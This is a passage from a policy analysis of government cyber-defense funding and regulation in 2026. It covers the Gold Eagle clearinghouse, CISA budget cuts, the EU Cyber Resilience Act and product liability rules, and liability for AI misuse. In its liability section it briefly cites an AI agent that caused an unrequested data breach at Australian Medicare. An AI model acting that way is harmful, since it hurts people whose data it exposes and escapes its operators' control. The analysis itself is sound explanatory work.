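A government has no AI model to sell, so it can buy a water utility a new controller as readily as AI credits. It can also fund work that doesn't benefit any single company enough for that company to fund it, such as the repair that PHP's developers left unfinished for months. In 2026 the US government took on more of this work while the president was asking Congress to cut the agency that would do much of it.

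### Four ways to supply defense

The right kind of public spending depends on who benefits from a defense and whether its supplier could charge them.

| What the government does | Defenses it suits | Kind of good | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for shared work | Patches, audits and rewrites of free software | Public | Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency |
| Subsidizes weak defenders | Installation, monitoring and new equipment | Private, with spillovers | Security tools for rural hospitals |
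| Runs a common service | Collecting, checking and distributing information about flaws | Public if open to all, club if restricted | The US clearinghouse Gold Eagle |
| Funds research and prizes | New methods that others can copy | Public once published | The AI Cyber Challenge |

A subsidy only needs to cover what the recipient won't pay. In the earlier example, a $50,000 controller would prevent $200,000 of expected losses. If $30,000 of those losses would fall on the utility and the rest on its customers, a grant of a little over $20,000 would change the utility's decision. A government that offered this amount instead of the full price could help more than twice as many utilities. The smaller grant fails if the utility can't raise the other $30,000 or has nobody to install the controller.

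A patch to free software needs direct funding, because collecting a few dollars from each of thousands of users could cost more than the patch.

A common service makes sense when serving one more user costs almost nothing. A national catalog of known flaws needs about the same staff whether a thousand organizations read it or a million, and a fee would only drive some of them away. Prizes suit problems where a government can recognize a solution but doesn't know who will find it. The government pays only for success, but entrants must finance their own attempts and may neglect anything the judges don't score.

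### Executive Order 14409 and Gold Eagle

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave CISA 30 days to start helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. The White House budget office had 30 days to look for existing grant money that could go to developers of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. The Treasury also had 30 days to form a clearinghouse that would coordinate scanning, check findings and help distribute patches. It launched the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on July 14, 12 days late.

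AI developers and infrastructure companies can voluntarily submit vulnerabilities that AI has found, and Gold Eagle's software checks the reports and removes duplicates. According to Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, a report that meets the standards for coordinated disclosure then opens a case in VINCE, an online platform that CERT/CC runs. The coordinators and the vendor of the affected software can discuss the flaw there before the public learns of it. CISA tells people making traditional reports to keep using VINCE directly.

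CERT/CC and CISA already use a shared method that sorts flaws into categories of urgency instead of giving them numerical scores, based partly on whether attackers are already using them. But *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a late July analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, noted that the administration hadn't explained how the clearinghouse would set priorities. Officials had said only that a team of industry and government engineers would rank and fix the flaws.

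Gold Eagle's validated findings go to software vendors, system operators, federal agencies and critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). At launch, its administrators were still building a way to send them without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Until a patch exists, the findings are a club good and worth stealing. Katie Moussouris, head of the consultancy Luta Security, warned in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that a single store of unpatched flaws would be a "juicy target".

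A voluntary clearinghouse such as Gold Eagle removes few duplicate reports until most of those who find flaws use it. If two companies find the same flaw and each has an independent 20% chance of reporting it, Gold Eagle receives both reports only 4% of the time, compared with 64% if each has an 80% chance. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard doubts that people will think of the clearinghouse first when they find a flaw, but expects them to use it when a problem needs national coordination.

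Companies also have legal reasons to withhold information. A 2015 information-sharing law can protect them from lawsuits and from public disclosure of what they share. When Gold Eagle launched, the law was due to expire on September 30. It had already lapsed a year earlier, and Congress had revived it only through short extensions. A White House official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal. K&L Gates said companies shouldn't assume the law covers a report that passes through a university's platform. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that firms would be especially wary of reporting flaws that have no fix yet.

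Some specialists think the program is unnecessary. Alex Stamos, security chief at the code-security company Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was already doing the job well. Akrites, Athena and Lightwell overlap with the program. Lorenc also thinks the worry about false reports is somewhat outdated because companies have become better at filtering them.

The case for a government role is stronger when it comes to prioritizing patches. Intelligence agencies know which industries foreign hackers are preparing to attack, so they can tell a power company which of a hundred patches to install first. Coalitions of companies rarely have this information and would have little reason to share it with non-members. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, expects these warnings to be most useful to towns and small operators that can't find flaws themselves.

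### The money and staff behind the order

The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle would use "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government", but gave no budget, number of staff or target for patches. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found it unclear how agencies would pay for the clearinghouse or for the wider help to states and local authorities. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027.

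Moussouris said CERT/CC didn't have enough funded analysts for a program of this size, so reports could wait weeks or months. As a rough estimate, if each of Anthropic's 150 or so weekly reports to open-source projects took an analyst four hours, that company's reports alone would occupy 15 people full time. Better filtering would reduce the workload.

CISA, which helps run Gold Eagle, has lost nearly 1,000 employees since Trump took office, almost a third of its workforce, as Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, reported in August. Its acting director planned to hire about 300. The agency's budget has been shrinking too, though Congress has resisted the largest cuts:

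| Stage | CISA's annual budget |
|---|---|
| Start of the second Trump administration | Roughly $3 billion |
| House panel's vote for fiscal 2026 | $2.7 billion |
| Legislation that Congress advanced for fiscal 2026 | $2.6 billion |
| White House request for fiscal 2027 | Slightly over $2 billion |
| House Republican bill for fiscal 2027 | $2.4 billion |

The White House asked to cut the budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) by $495 million for 2026, and a House panel approved a cut of $134 million, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Softens CISA Budget Cut*. The 2027 request would cut $707 million according to one budget document and $361 million according to another, probably because they start from different baselines, as CyberScoop's *Trump budget proposal would cut hundreds of millions more from CISA* explains. The larger cut could lead to 900 more layoffs,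 according to Clark and Mannix (2026) in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*.

The House bill includes $31 million to hire for the most important positions (CyberScoop, *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut*). In mid-November, Congress still hadn't settled full-year federal spending ahead of a December deadline (Datoc and Sivak, 2026, *Full appropriations bill before December deadline is 'on the table'*).

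A smaller budget doesn't necessarily weaken defense. Republicans describe some of the cuts as removing duplicate contracts and positions, and AI may let fewer analysts handle more alerts. But CISA has also closed offices that dealt with outside organizations, and Stamos said it had frozen many partnerships with infrastructure operators. A rural hospital with no security staff needs such contact more than it needs another list of flaws. In October CISA began a yearlong review of its services, with a sharper focus on threats to infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

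Gold Eagle's results are hard to judge. The White House said in July that it had begun taking in and ranking vulnerabilities, but the government doesn't appear to have published how many the program has helped fix. Moussouris urged officials to record a baseline at the start, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the program had helped. It would be useful to compare the time from report to patch for flaws that went through Gold Eagle with the time for similar flaws that didn't, and to measure the share of small operators that installed the fix.

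### What earlier public funding has achieved

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency funds open-source software directly. It began in 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund, with money from the federal economics ministry. By late 2024 it had invested more than €23 million in about 60 projects, an average of nearly €400,000 each. The repair that followed its PHP audit stalled, which suggests that a funder should also set aside money to fix the problems an audit finds.

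DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 and offered $29.5 million in prizes. In the final, AI systems from seven teams worked without human help to find and patch flaws that the organizers had planted in real open-source code. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the code and wrote patches for 11.

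The contest's main product was the finalists' software, which they agreed to release for anyone to use. The 18 real flaws found would have been very poor value on their own, at $1.6 million each in prize money. It is unclear how much the prizes sped up the development of such tools. Less than a year after the final, Mythos Preview was flagging thousands of serious flaws in open-source projects, and Anthropic had commercial reasons to develop it even without the prizes. The contest also couldn't test whether busy maintainers would accept the patches.

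*Does More Money for Open Source Software Mean Better Security?* (2024), from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, is the most direct attempt to measure whether funding improves open-source security. It compared the public funding records of widely used Python and JavaScript packages with their results on the OpenSSF Scorecard, a set of automated checks of security practices, such as whether a second person reviews code changes. Funded projects tended to follow more of the recommended practices, but the relationship was modest.

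This is weak evidence that a grant would make a given project safer. Well-run projects may attract donors more easily, in which case good security leads to funding rather than the reverse. The funding records leave out developers whose employers pay them to work on a project. The Scorecard measures practices, so a project can score well and still contain a serious flaw. Much of the funding wasn't meant for security, so the results could understate the effect of a grant dedicated to it.

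A funder could better measure the effect of its grants by awarding them through a lottery. If 200 qualified projects applied for 100 grants, it could choose the winners at random and compare how quickly the funded and unfunded projects fixed serious flaws over the next two years. With only 100 grants available, 100 projects would go unfunded under any selection method.

### Proposals for new spending

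Several groups have proposed larger programs. In April, Kertai and Castro asked Congress for a one-time $500 million matching-credit program. The money would support the use of advanced AI to find and reduce vulnerabilities in critical or widely used systems. They made the proposal in *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, which is affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank.

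Kertai and Castro justify the amount on the grounds that cyberattacks cost the US tens of billions of dollars a year. If the total were $50 billion, the program would only have to prevent 1% of one year's losses to pay for itself. But total losses don't show how much another scan would prevent. Like donated credits, the program would also do little for a small utility unless it paid for repairs.

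CSIS wants a coalition of private companies, preferably with encouragement from the White House, to help secure open-source software, smaller businesses and the old control systems in water and power plants. CSIS expects these defenders to fall behind without help because they often lack money, expertise and urgency. The companies would contribute tools, money and technical experts, and Congress would fund some of the work by nonprofits. CSIS's summary gives no dollar amount. Smaller businesses that move to the cloud already get better protection, so the coalition could achieve more by concentrating on control systems that need custom repairs.

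In work published in February 2026, Dykstra and Yurcik compare cybersecurity to public health and propose a federal cyber public health system. Health agencies count cases of a disease and look for its causes across a whole population, including people who can't pay for a doctor. A cyber equivalent could begin by counting breaches. The comparison is limited because hackers, unlike viruses, may read an agency's reports and change their plans.

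CSIS suggests a new federally funded research center that would collect reports of breaches, remove the victims' names, sort the attacks into consistent categories and publish trends every quarter. Private firms have little reason to supply this information, because reporting a breach embarrasses the victim and the benefit goes to others.

*The Great Refactor* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes a new research organization with $100 million to rewrite 100 million lines of critical open-source code using AI. The code would be rewritten in Rust, a programming language that prevents most errors in how a program handles memory. Such errors have caused a large share of the serious vulnerabilities in software written in older languages such as C. Rewriting the code would remove most of these errors, so maintainers wouldn't have to find and patch them one at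 a time.

The budget comes to $1 per line, which was possible only with extensive automation. Producing the code may now be easier than proving to users that the new version behaves like the old one, including in odd cases that their own software depends on, and maintaining it afterward. If the original maintainers don't adopt the rewrite, the project could end up with two versions to secure and most users still on the old one.

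### Will public money replace private money?

Public money can discourage private contributions to the same work. In the earlier example based on Varian's model, firm B bought three units of protection for a system it shared with firm A, although the best level was four. If the government supplies one unit for $100,000, B will cut its own purchase to two, because it still wants only three in total, and the system will be no safer than before.

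A conditional offer would work much better. The fourth unit is worth $80,000 to B and costs $100,000, so the government could pay B a little over $20,000 toward it on condition that B keeps buying the first three. This requires the government to know what B would have bought without the subsidy, which B has a strong incentive to hide.

Matching reduces the problem because the government pays only when the recipient does. For the company that spends $145,000 on security when the best level for society is $500,000, a dollar-for-dollar match raises the total to about $246,000 and cuts expected losses by about $430,000. But the company's share drops to $123,000, so some of the public money replaces its own. To reach $500,000, the government would have to pay five dollars for each dollar from the company.

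Kertai and Castro's program could face a larger version of this problem. Five months after they proposed it, OpenAI made its $1 billion pledge. If a matching program had counted that pledge as the private share, it would have paid $500 million to match money OpenAI was willing to give anyway. Congress could avoid this by matching only commitments above what a company had already announced, though companies might then delay their announcements.

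Displacement is a weaker objection to public funding where companies contribute very little. Most businesses that run PHP give its foundation nothing, so a public grant has few private donations to replace. Public money can also attract private help, as it probably did before the PHP emergency.

### Delay and political control

Public programs often move more slowly than the technology. DARPA's contest took two years, and a grant program that needs a new appropriation, a call for applications and a review could easily take more than a year. Money that arrives after the defenders' window has closed can still pay for useful repairs, but attackers will have had time to exploit some of the flaws.

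Gold Eagle shows that a government can act faster. It started six weeks after the order, partly because CERT/CC already had a platform and procedures. It also started without dedicated money, so the government avoided a procurement delay but accepted a possible shortage of analysts. Standing funds would be better, because an agency that already has money and approved suppliers can pay for an urgent repair within days.

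A government can also cut or redirect defense for political reasons. In its budget requests for both 2026 and 2027, the White House says that cutting CISA's budget would end "weaponization and waste", and refers to the agency's past work on misinformation. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said CISA was spending $2 million on countering information operations in 2023. That is about 0.3% of the proposed $707 million cut, so ending that work can't account for most of the savings. The administration's supporters could reply that an agency needs to stay out of political disputes to keep the public's trust, but that would justify only the small part of the cut that comes from ending this work.

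Government personnel and access to AI models can change as suddenly as budgets. In June the administration forced Anthropic to take two of its most capable models offline over security worries, and relaxed the order weeks later. In July officials said Gold Eagle would use Anthropic's Mythos to hunt for vulnerabilities. On November 19 the White House fired Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director who had presented the clearinghouse to reporters (Lim, 2026, *White House fires National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross*). A source told Lim that the change would strengthen the cybersecurity team. Even if it does, companies deciding whether to report their unpatched flaws have to consider who will be in charge next year.

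Putting a service in an independent research center can protect it from some of this. Such centers have to remain objective and generally can't compete with private firms. CERT/CC has coordinated disclosures from one since 1988. These centers still depend on federal money. Funding from several governments would offer more protection, because no single election could end it.

### Free riding between countries

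A patch to free software protects users in every country, so governments can free ride on each other as firms do. Suppose a repair costs €1 million and would save users €10 million, divided among countries in proportion to the size of their economies. Germany, with less than 5% of the world economy, would save under €500,000, so it would not pay for the repair if it counted only its own savings. The US, with about a quarter, would save about €2.5 million and would gain even if it paid for the repair alone. The members of the European Union would together save more than €1.5 million, so they would also gain by funding it jointly.

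Germany pays for this kind of work anyway. Its government may value having an independent software supply as well as avoiding losses, or it may be less inclined to free ride than the theory predicts, like the participants in Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiment.

For some services, one large payer has been enough. The US funds the CVE program, a catalog that gives each publicly known vulnerability a standard identifier, and defenders worldwide use it. Other countries contribute little, but the US has good reason to pay because its own agencies and companies depend on the catalog. This free riding is unfair to American taxpayers, but it does not necessarily cause a shortage.

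It is risky for everyone to depend on decisions in one country. American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* (2026) reported in the spring that AI-driven threats, old infrastructure and political fights over funding were all straining the catalog, which a panel of security leaders called "weirdly fragile". A bank in another country has no vote on that funding and could lose the shared names it uses to match patches to flaws. Several governments could each pay a fixed share without raising the total. But each would be tempted to cut its share when its budget was tight, and excluding those that did would make the catalog less useful to everyone else.

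Local defenses don't have this problem, because most of the benefit goes to the people who pay, as when a state helps protect its own water utilities. In August, California announced an AI Cyber Defense Program to find vulnerabilities, strengthen networks and respond to incidents across state systems and critical infrastructure. A state has much less reason to pay for repairs to shared code such as PHP, so federal and international money does the most good there. Poorer states may still need federal help with their utilities, since the towns that can least afford a technician are often in those states.

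## Liability, mandates and secure-by-design rules

A government can also get companies to spend their own money on defense by making them pay for the losses they cause or by requiring specific precautions. Suppose a software vendor could spend $2 million to cut the chance of a serious breach from 8% to 3%. A breach would cost the vendor $10 million and its customers $90 million. The precaution would reduce expected losses by $5 million, but the vendor would save only $0.5 million of that, so it declines. If the law made the vendor compensate its customers in full, it would save the whole $5 million and would take the precaution.

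Partial compensation can be enough. The vendor would take the precaution if it expected to pay more than a third of its customers' losses, because 5% of $40 million is $2 million. Full liability also wouldn't make the vendor spend wastefully. If the precaution cost $6 million, the vendor would do better to skip it and compensate any victims, which is also cheaper for society. But liability has less effect on a vendor that couldn't pay the $90 million.

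### What courts and regulators need to know

A negligence rule makes only careless vendors pay, so courts need a test for carelessness. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed asking whether a precaution would have cost less than the expected loss it would have prevented. The $2 million precaution costs far less than that, so a vendor that skips it is negligent. If the vendor takes the precaution, its customers bear the remaining 3% chance of losing $90 million, an expected loss of $2.7 million.

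Strict liability makes the vendor pay for harm from a defective product even if the vendor was careful. The court doesn't have to judge the vendor's precautions, and the vendor has a reason to look for precautions that no court would think to demand.

A safe harbor protects a vendor from liability if it follows a list of approved practices. If the list leaves out the $2 million precaution, the vendor would again save only $0.5 million from it, so it does not take the precaution. An outdated safe harbor can therefore remove an incentive that ordinary negligence law would have provided.

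A direct mandate requires the precaution whether or not anyone has suffered a loss. It works even when victims can't trace their losses to a particular company, but the regulator has to choose the right precautions in advance and catch firms that ignore them. Skipping the precaution saves the vendor a net $1.5 million, so a $15 million fine would deter the vendor only if the chance of having to pay was above 10%.

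| Rule | What the court or regulator must know | Who bears the remaining $2.7 million | Effect on small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whether the precaution was worth its cost | Customers | Unclear standard, high legal costs |
| Strict liability | Whether a defect caused the loss | The vendor | One large claim can bankrupt them |
| Safe harbor | Which practices are good enough, and whether the vendor followed them | Customers | Predictable, if they can afford the practices |
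| Direct mandate | Which precautions to require before any breach | Customers, unless liability also applies | Fixed costs fall on fewer sales |

Fixed compliance costs can burden firms with low sales much more than firms with high sales. Compliance that costs $200,000 adds $2 to each unit for a firm that sells 100,000 units, and $200 for a firm that sells 1,000.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

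Secure by design is the principle that a product's maker, not its user, should remove common classes of vulnerability before sale. The European Union made this principle a legal duty in the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network. Cars and medical devices are covered by separate rules.

Makers will have to ship products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must then fix flaws without delay for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

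One requirement deals directly with externalities by making manufacturers limit the harm their products do to other devices and networks. Healey and colleagues describe what happens without such a rule. In 2016 hackers took over hundreds of thousands of webcams and similar devices, many still with their default passwords, and used them to disrupt large parts of the internet in North America. Most of the harm fell on people who had never bought the devices, so neither buyers nor manufacturers had much reason to prevent it.

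Most of the act applies from December 11, 2027, but makers have had to report attacks since September 11, 2026. Until then, companies had disclosed vulnerabilities mainly through voluntary sharing (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026). A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send details. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first two deadlines are the same for severe security incidents, but the final report is due a month after the detailed one.

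This duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used the flaw, so a flaw that AI finds in a laboratory doesn't trigger it. A firewall maker with European customers would have had to report within a day of learning that hackers had used the October PHP flaws to break into its products.

The reporting system started on time. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the online tool for these reports and upgraded it on November 4, according to its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. The main deadline was also unchanged in September, when NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* restated it. Since August 2, a new provision has aligned the cybersecurity requirement in the EU's AI Act with the Cyber Resilience Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Skadden's *Commission Proposes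 Significant Changes to EU Digital Rules* (2025) reports that the European Commission has also proposed a single portal for incident reports under several other laws.

The act does little for equipment already in use. The reporting duty covers products sold before December 2027, but the security requirements apply to them only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. A water utility's old controller can stay insecure until the utility replaces it. The act also can't make a company issue patches after it has gone out of business. It only requires the company to warn regulators and, as far as possible, users before it closes.

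### How the act treats open-source software

The act's requirements for makers apply to commercial products, so a volunteer who publishes code outside any business doesn't have to meet them. The act also creates a category with lighter duties, the open-source steward, for organizations that give sustained support to free software meant for commercial use. The PHP Foundation would probably qualify. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with regulators and report exploited flaws to the extent that it is involved in development. It can't be fined for breaking the act.

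Stewards' duty to report comes from an article that doesn't apply until December 2027. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) lists both manufacturers and stewards as having to report, but ENISA writes in its description of the platform that stewards will use it "once applicable".

The act's most useful rule for shared code applies to companies that build free software into their products. A company that finds a flaw in a free component must tell the maintainers and give them the code for any fix it has written. This makes it harder to keep a repair as a club good when it could become a public good at little extra cost.

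The same rule could add to the congestion maintainers already face. If 400 companies use a library and 5% of them find the same flaw, the maintainers could get 20 reports. The companies must also check that free components don't make their products insecure, and many will probably send the maintainers questionnaires. The Commission can set up voluntary security attestations for open-source projects, which would let many companies rely on one assessment, but somebody would have to fund it.

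### Which losses the new product liability rules cover

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) adds strict liability to these mandates. It counts software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet, and is due to apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a substantial modification or update after that date can bring an older product under the new rules.

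A maker can't escape liability through its contract terms or by arguing that a hacker exploited the defect. It can also be liable for failing to supply a security update needed to keep the product safe. If the owner negligently failed to install an available update, a court can reduce the compensation, so owners still have a reason to install updates.

Only individuals can claim, and only for some kinds of loss:

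| Loss after an attack on a defective product | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death, injury or medically recognized psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to a person's home or car | Yes |
| Family photos wiped from a home computer | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
| Damage to equipment used only for work | No |
| Destruction of business data | No |
| Theft of personal information | No, though privacy law may apply |
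| Lost production and other purely financial losses | No |

These limits leave out much of the damage from cyberattacks. Suppose individuals' covered losses make up only $9 million of the $90 million in the earlier example. The precaution would then save the vendor $0.95 million instead of $0.5 million, still less than half its cost. The directive gives a stronger incentive to a maker of car software or heart monitors than to a maker of accounting software.

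Victims of a cyberattack often can't prove what caused their loss. Suppose five companies each leaked the same person's identity number, and a criminal then used it to take out a loan. If the companies are equally likely to be the source, each has only a 20% chance of being responsible. A court that requires proof that a company more likely than not caused the loss would hold none of them liable. A regulator can penalize all five for poor security without showing which leak led to the loan.

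The directive doesn't cover that theft, but it makes claims for the losses it does cover easier to prove. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the victim may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. A court must also presume a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. A manufacturer that violates the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore face lawsuits as well as fines.

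Business groups object to these presumptions. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that one such group, the European Justice Forum, has asked the Commission to clarify the presumptions, and that executives and lawyers at a meeting in March warned of more litigation. Makers can rebut the presumptions, but a small firm may find it cheaper to settle than to pay experts to help it do so.

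EU states must write the directive into their own law, but many are late. By September, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to the Drug & Device Law Blog (2026). Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* lists twelve more with draft laws, including Germany, Italy and Poland. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company.

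### American contracts, pledges and federal policy

The US has no equivalent of either law. Software users typically give up the right to sue the maker when they accept its terms of service, as Healey and colleagues explain. Business contracts often cap the vendor's liability instead. US courts also tend to reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, which are the most common kind after a cyberattack.

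Delta Air Lines said the outage caused by a faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024 cost it more than $500 million, while CrowdStrike said their contract capped its liability at single-digit millions. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence, which can sometimes override such a cap. In the earlier example, a $5 million cap would make the $2 million precaution worth only $0.75 million to the vendor.

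President Biden's 2023 cybersecurity strategy proposed making vendors liable for insecure software, with a safe harbor for those that followed good development practices. Congress didn't pass such a law. In 2024 CISA introduced a voluntary secure-by-design pledge, which 68 companies signed at its launch. They promised to work toward seven goals within a year, including fewer default passwords and wider use of multi-factor login. The pledge could help buyers compare vendors that published their progress, but CISA couldn't penalize companies that made no progress.

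The government has more power as a customer. In 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies equipment with software vulnerabilities. The case relied on a law against making false claims to the government, so private hospitals with the same equipment couldn't use it to recover their losses. In January 2026 the White House budget office stopped requiring vendors across the government to attest that they developed software securely, and let each agency set its own requirements. This reduces paperwork, but a vendor may face a different standard at each agency or none at all.

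### Does cheap AI code review raise the standard of care?

A company can be negligent even when it follows its industry's usual practice. In a 1932 case, Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no reliable radios to receive weather warnings. Most other tugs didn't have them either, but radios were cheap and the danger was serious. A court could apply the same reasoning to a vendor that releases software without using AI to review it, even if its competitors do the same.

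The cost of care should include checking the findings and making repairs, as well as running the scan. In Contrast Security's example, checking all the findings would have cost $128,000. If checking them would prevent $50,000 of expected losses, the vendor could reasonably skip it. If better filtering removed nine in ten findings without losing the important ones, checking the rest would cost about $13,000. The vendor would then be careless to skip it, unless the repairs would cost more than about $37,000. Better filtering can therefore raise the standard of care without any change in the law.

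The EU directive lets a maker avoid liability if the defect was impossible to discover, a rule known as the development risk defense. The test is whether the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time could have revealed the defect, even if the maker didn't have that knowledge. The relevant period can include the years after sale when the maker can still send updates. If a widely available AI model could have found the defect during those years, the defense will be hard to use.

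The meaning of "accessible" is less clear for a model such as Mythos Preview, which only about 50 partners could use at first. Courts will have to decide whether a small vendor outside that group should be liable for a flaw that only such a model could find. The result may also vary by country. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, found that Germany, Sweden and seven other states had chosen to keep the defense, while Finland's draft law left it out.

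Liability can also discourage companies from looking for flaws. If a vendor scans its code with AI and leaves thousands of findings unreviewed, a court could order it to hand them over, and a victim could use them to show that the vendor ignored warnings. The vendor can avoid creating this evidence by not scanning. Strict liability reduces this problem because the vendor pays for the defect whether or not it looked for it. The Cyber Resilience Act also requires regular security testing, so from December 2027 a maker that avoids testing will be breaking the law.

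Fear of lawsuits also affects what companies write down after a breach. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found that lawyers often direct breach investigations and discourage written reports to keep the findings out of court. This deprives other companies of lessons they could have used. The Cyber Resilience Act addresses part of the problem by providing that reporting doesn't in itself increase a company's liability, but the company may still be liable for the flaw it reported.

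### Should AI developers answer for misuse?

Liability is harder to assign when a hacker uses an AI model, because the developer didn't choose the target or carry out the attack. CNAS recommended in May 2026 that lawmakers settle liability for AI misuse and misalignment in legislation instead of leaving it to lawsuits. Developers would then know earlier what they might owe, but the recommendation leaves open how strict the standard should be. CNAS also wants companies to disclose certain severe risks to the government, particularly those from models they use internally, and wants governments to favor safe AI in their purchasing.

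Full liability for misuse could make developers spend too much on some precautions. Suppose a developer can pay $3 million to monitor its customers and stop attacks that would cause $10 million of expected losses. If the attackers gave up, society would gain $7 million. But if nine in ten switched to another model and did the same damage, the monitoring would prevent only $1 million of losses. A developer liable for all the harm done with its own model would still pay for the monitoring, because its expected liability would fall by $10 million. This is the diversion externality again, with attackers moving between AI models instead of between victims.

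Monitoring prevents more harm while a developer's model is well ahead of the alternatives, because attackers have no equally good model to switch to. A strict rule therefore makes more sense for the most advanced models than for models that attackers can easily replace. The rule would need regular updating, since today's best model may soon have open-weight rivals.

Open-weight models pose a further problem because their developers can do little about misuse after release. Suppose a release would earn the developer $5 million, give defenders $50 million of benefits and enable $20 million of harm. Full liability would stop the release, although society would have gained a net $35 million. A negligence rule would discourage such releases less, because the developer would pay only if it had skipped reasonable testing or safeguards, but it would leave most victims without compensation.

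The case for liability is stronger when an AI agent causes harm that nobody requested. In the Australian Medicare breach, no criminal was involved and only OpenAI could supervise the agent. Similarly, under the EU directive, a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm the product causes. But a European government agency that suffered a similar breach couldn't claim its staff costs, because the directive compensates only individuals. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

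### Measured effects of security mandates

The two EU laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on breaches. The Commission must review the reporting platform by September 2028 and publish its first full evaluation of the Cyber Resilience Act by December 2030.

Older rules provide some evidence. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared US states before and after they required companies to tell people about breaches. The laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6% on average. The effect is modest, but notification is also fairly cheap. The laws may have made companies more careful or helped victims protect themselves, and the average doesn't separate the two.

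Deadlines also seem to speed up patching. Since 2021 CISA has required civilian federal agencies to fix flaws that attackers are known to be using, usually within weeks. Bitsight, a company that rates organizations' security, found in 2024 that these agencies met the deadlines more often than other organizations. But federal agencies may differ in other ways, and the comparison doesn't measure how many breaches the rule prevented.

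Companies can also comply without becoming much safer. Equifax's audit had found its patching problems before the breach, so a rule that only required an audit would have changed nothing. A better rule would have required Equifax to show that it had fixed the problems. For software vendors, regulators could measure how long serious flaws go unfixed and how many customers receive the patch, instead of checking whether a written policy exists. These measures need careful design, because a vendor could improve its average repair time by rating fewer flaws as serious.

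### Who has to screen DNA orders?

Voluntary rules are especially weak when one careless seller can defeat everyone else's precautions. Many large makers of synthetic DNA belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen both orders and customers. The consortium has estimated that its members hold about 80% of the market. But a person who wants a dangerous sequence can look for a seller outside the consortium, who may also charge less.

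Sellers that screen orders can still miss dangerous ones. Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported in 2024 that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers, and 36 shipped them. The fragments were not dangerous individually, and the test doesn't show that an amateur could have assembled a working virus, but it shows that joining a voluntary scheme is not enough if nobody tests how well its members screen.

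The US has tried to require screening through research funding. Under a 2024 White House framework, federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic DNA only from makers that screened their orders and verified their customers. Makers would check any sequence of at least 200 nucleotides, the units of DNA, and that threshold was to drop to 50 in October 2026. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. The administration's AI Action Plan that July called for an enforceable version of the requirement and a way for makers to share information about suspicious customers.

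A funding condition applies to university researchers, who are unlikely to be planning an attack, and does not cover a criminal who pays privately. It can still protect against that criminal by encouraging DNA makers to screen orders. If a company earns $1 million a year from federally funded laboratories and screening costs $100,000, it has a good reason to screen to keep those customers, and it may find it simplest to check every order. The condition gives companies without such customers no reason to start screening.

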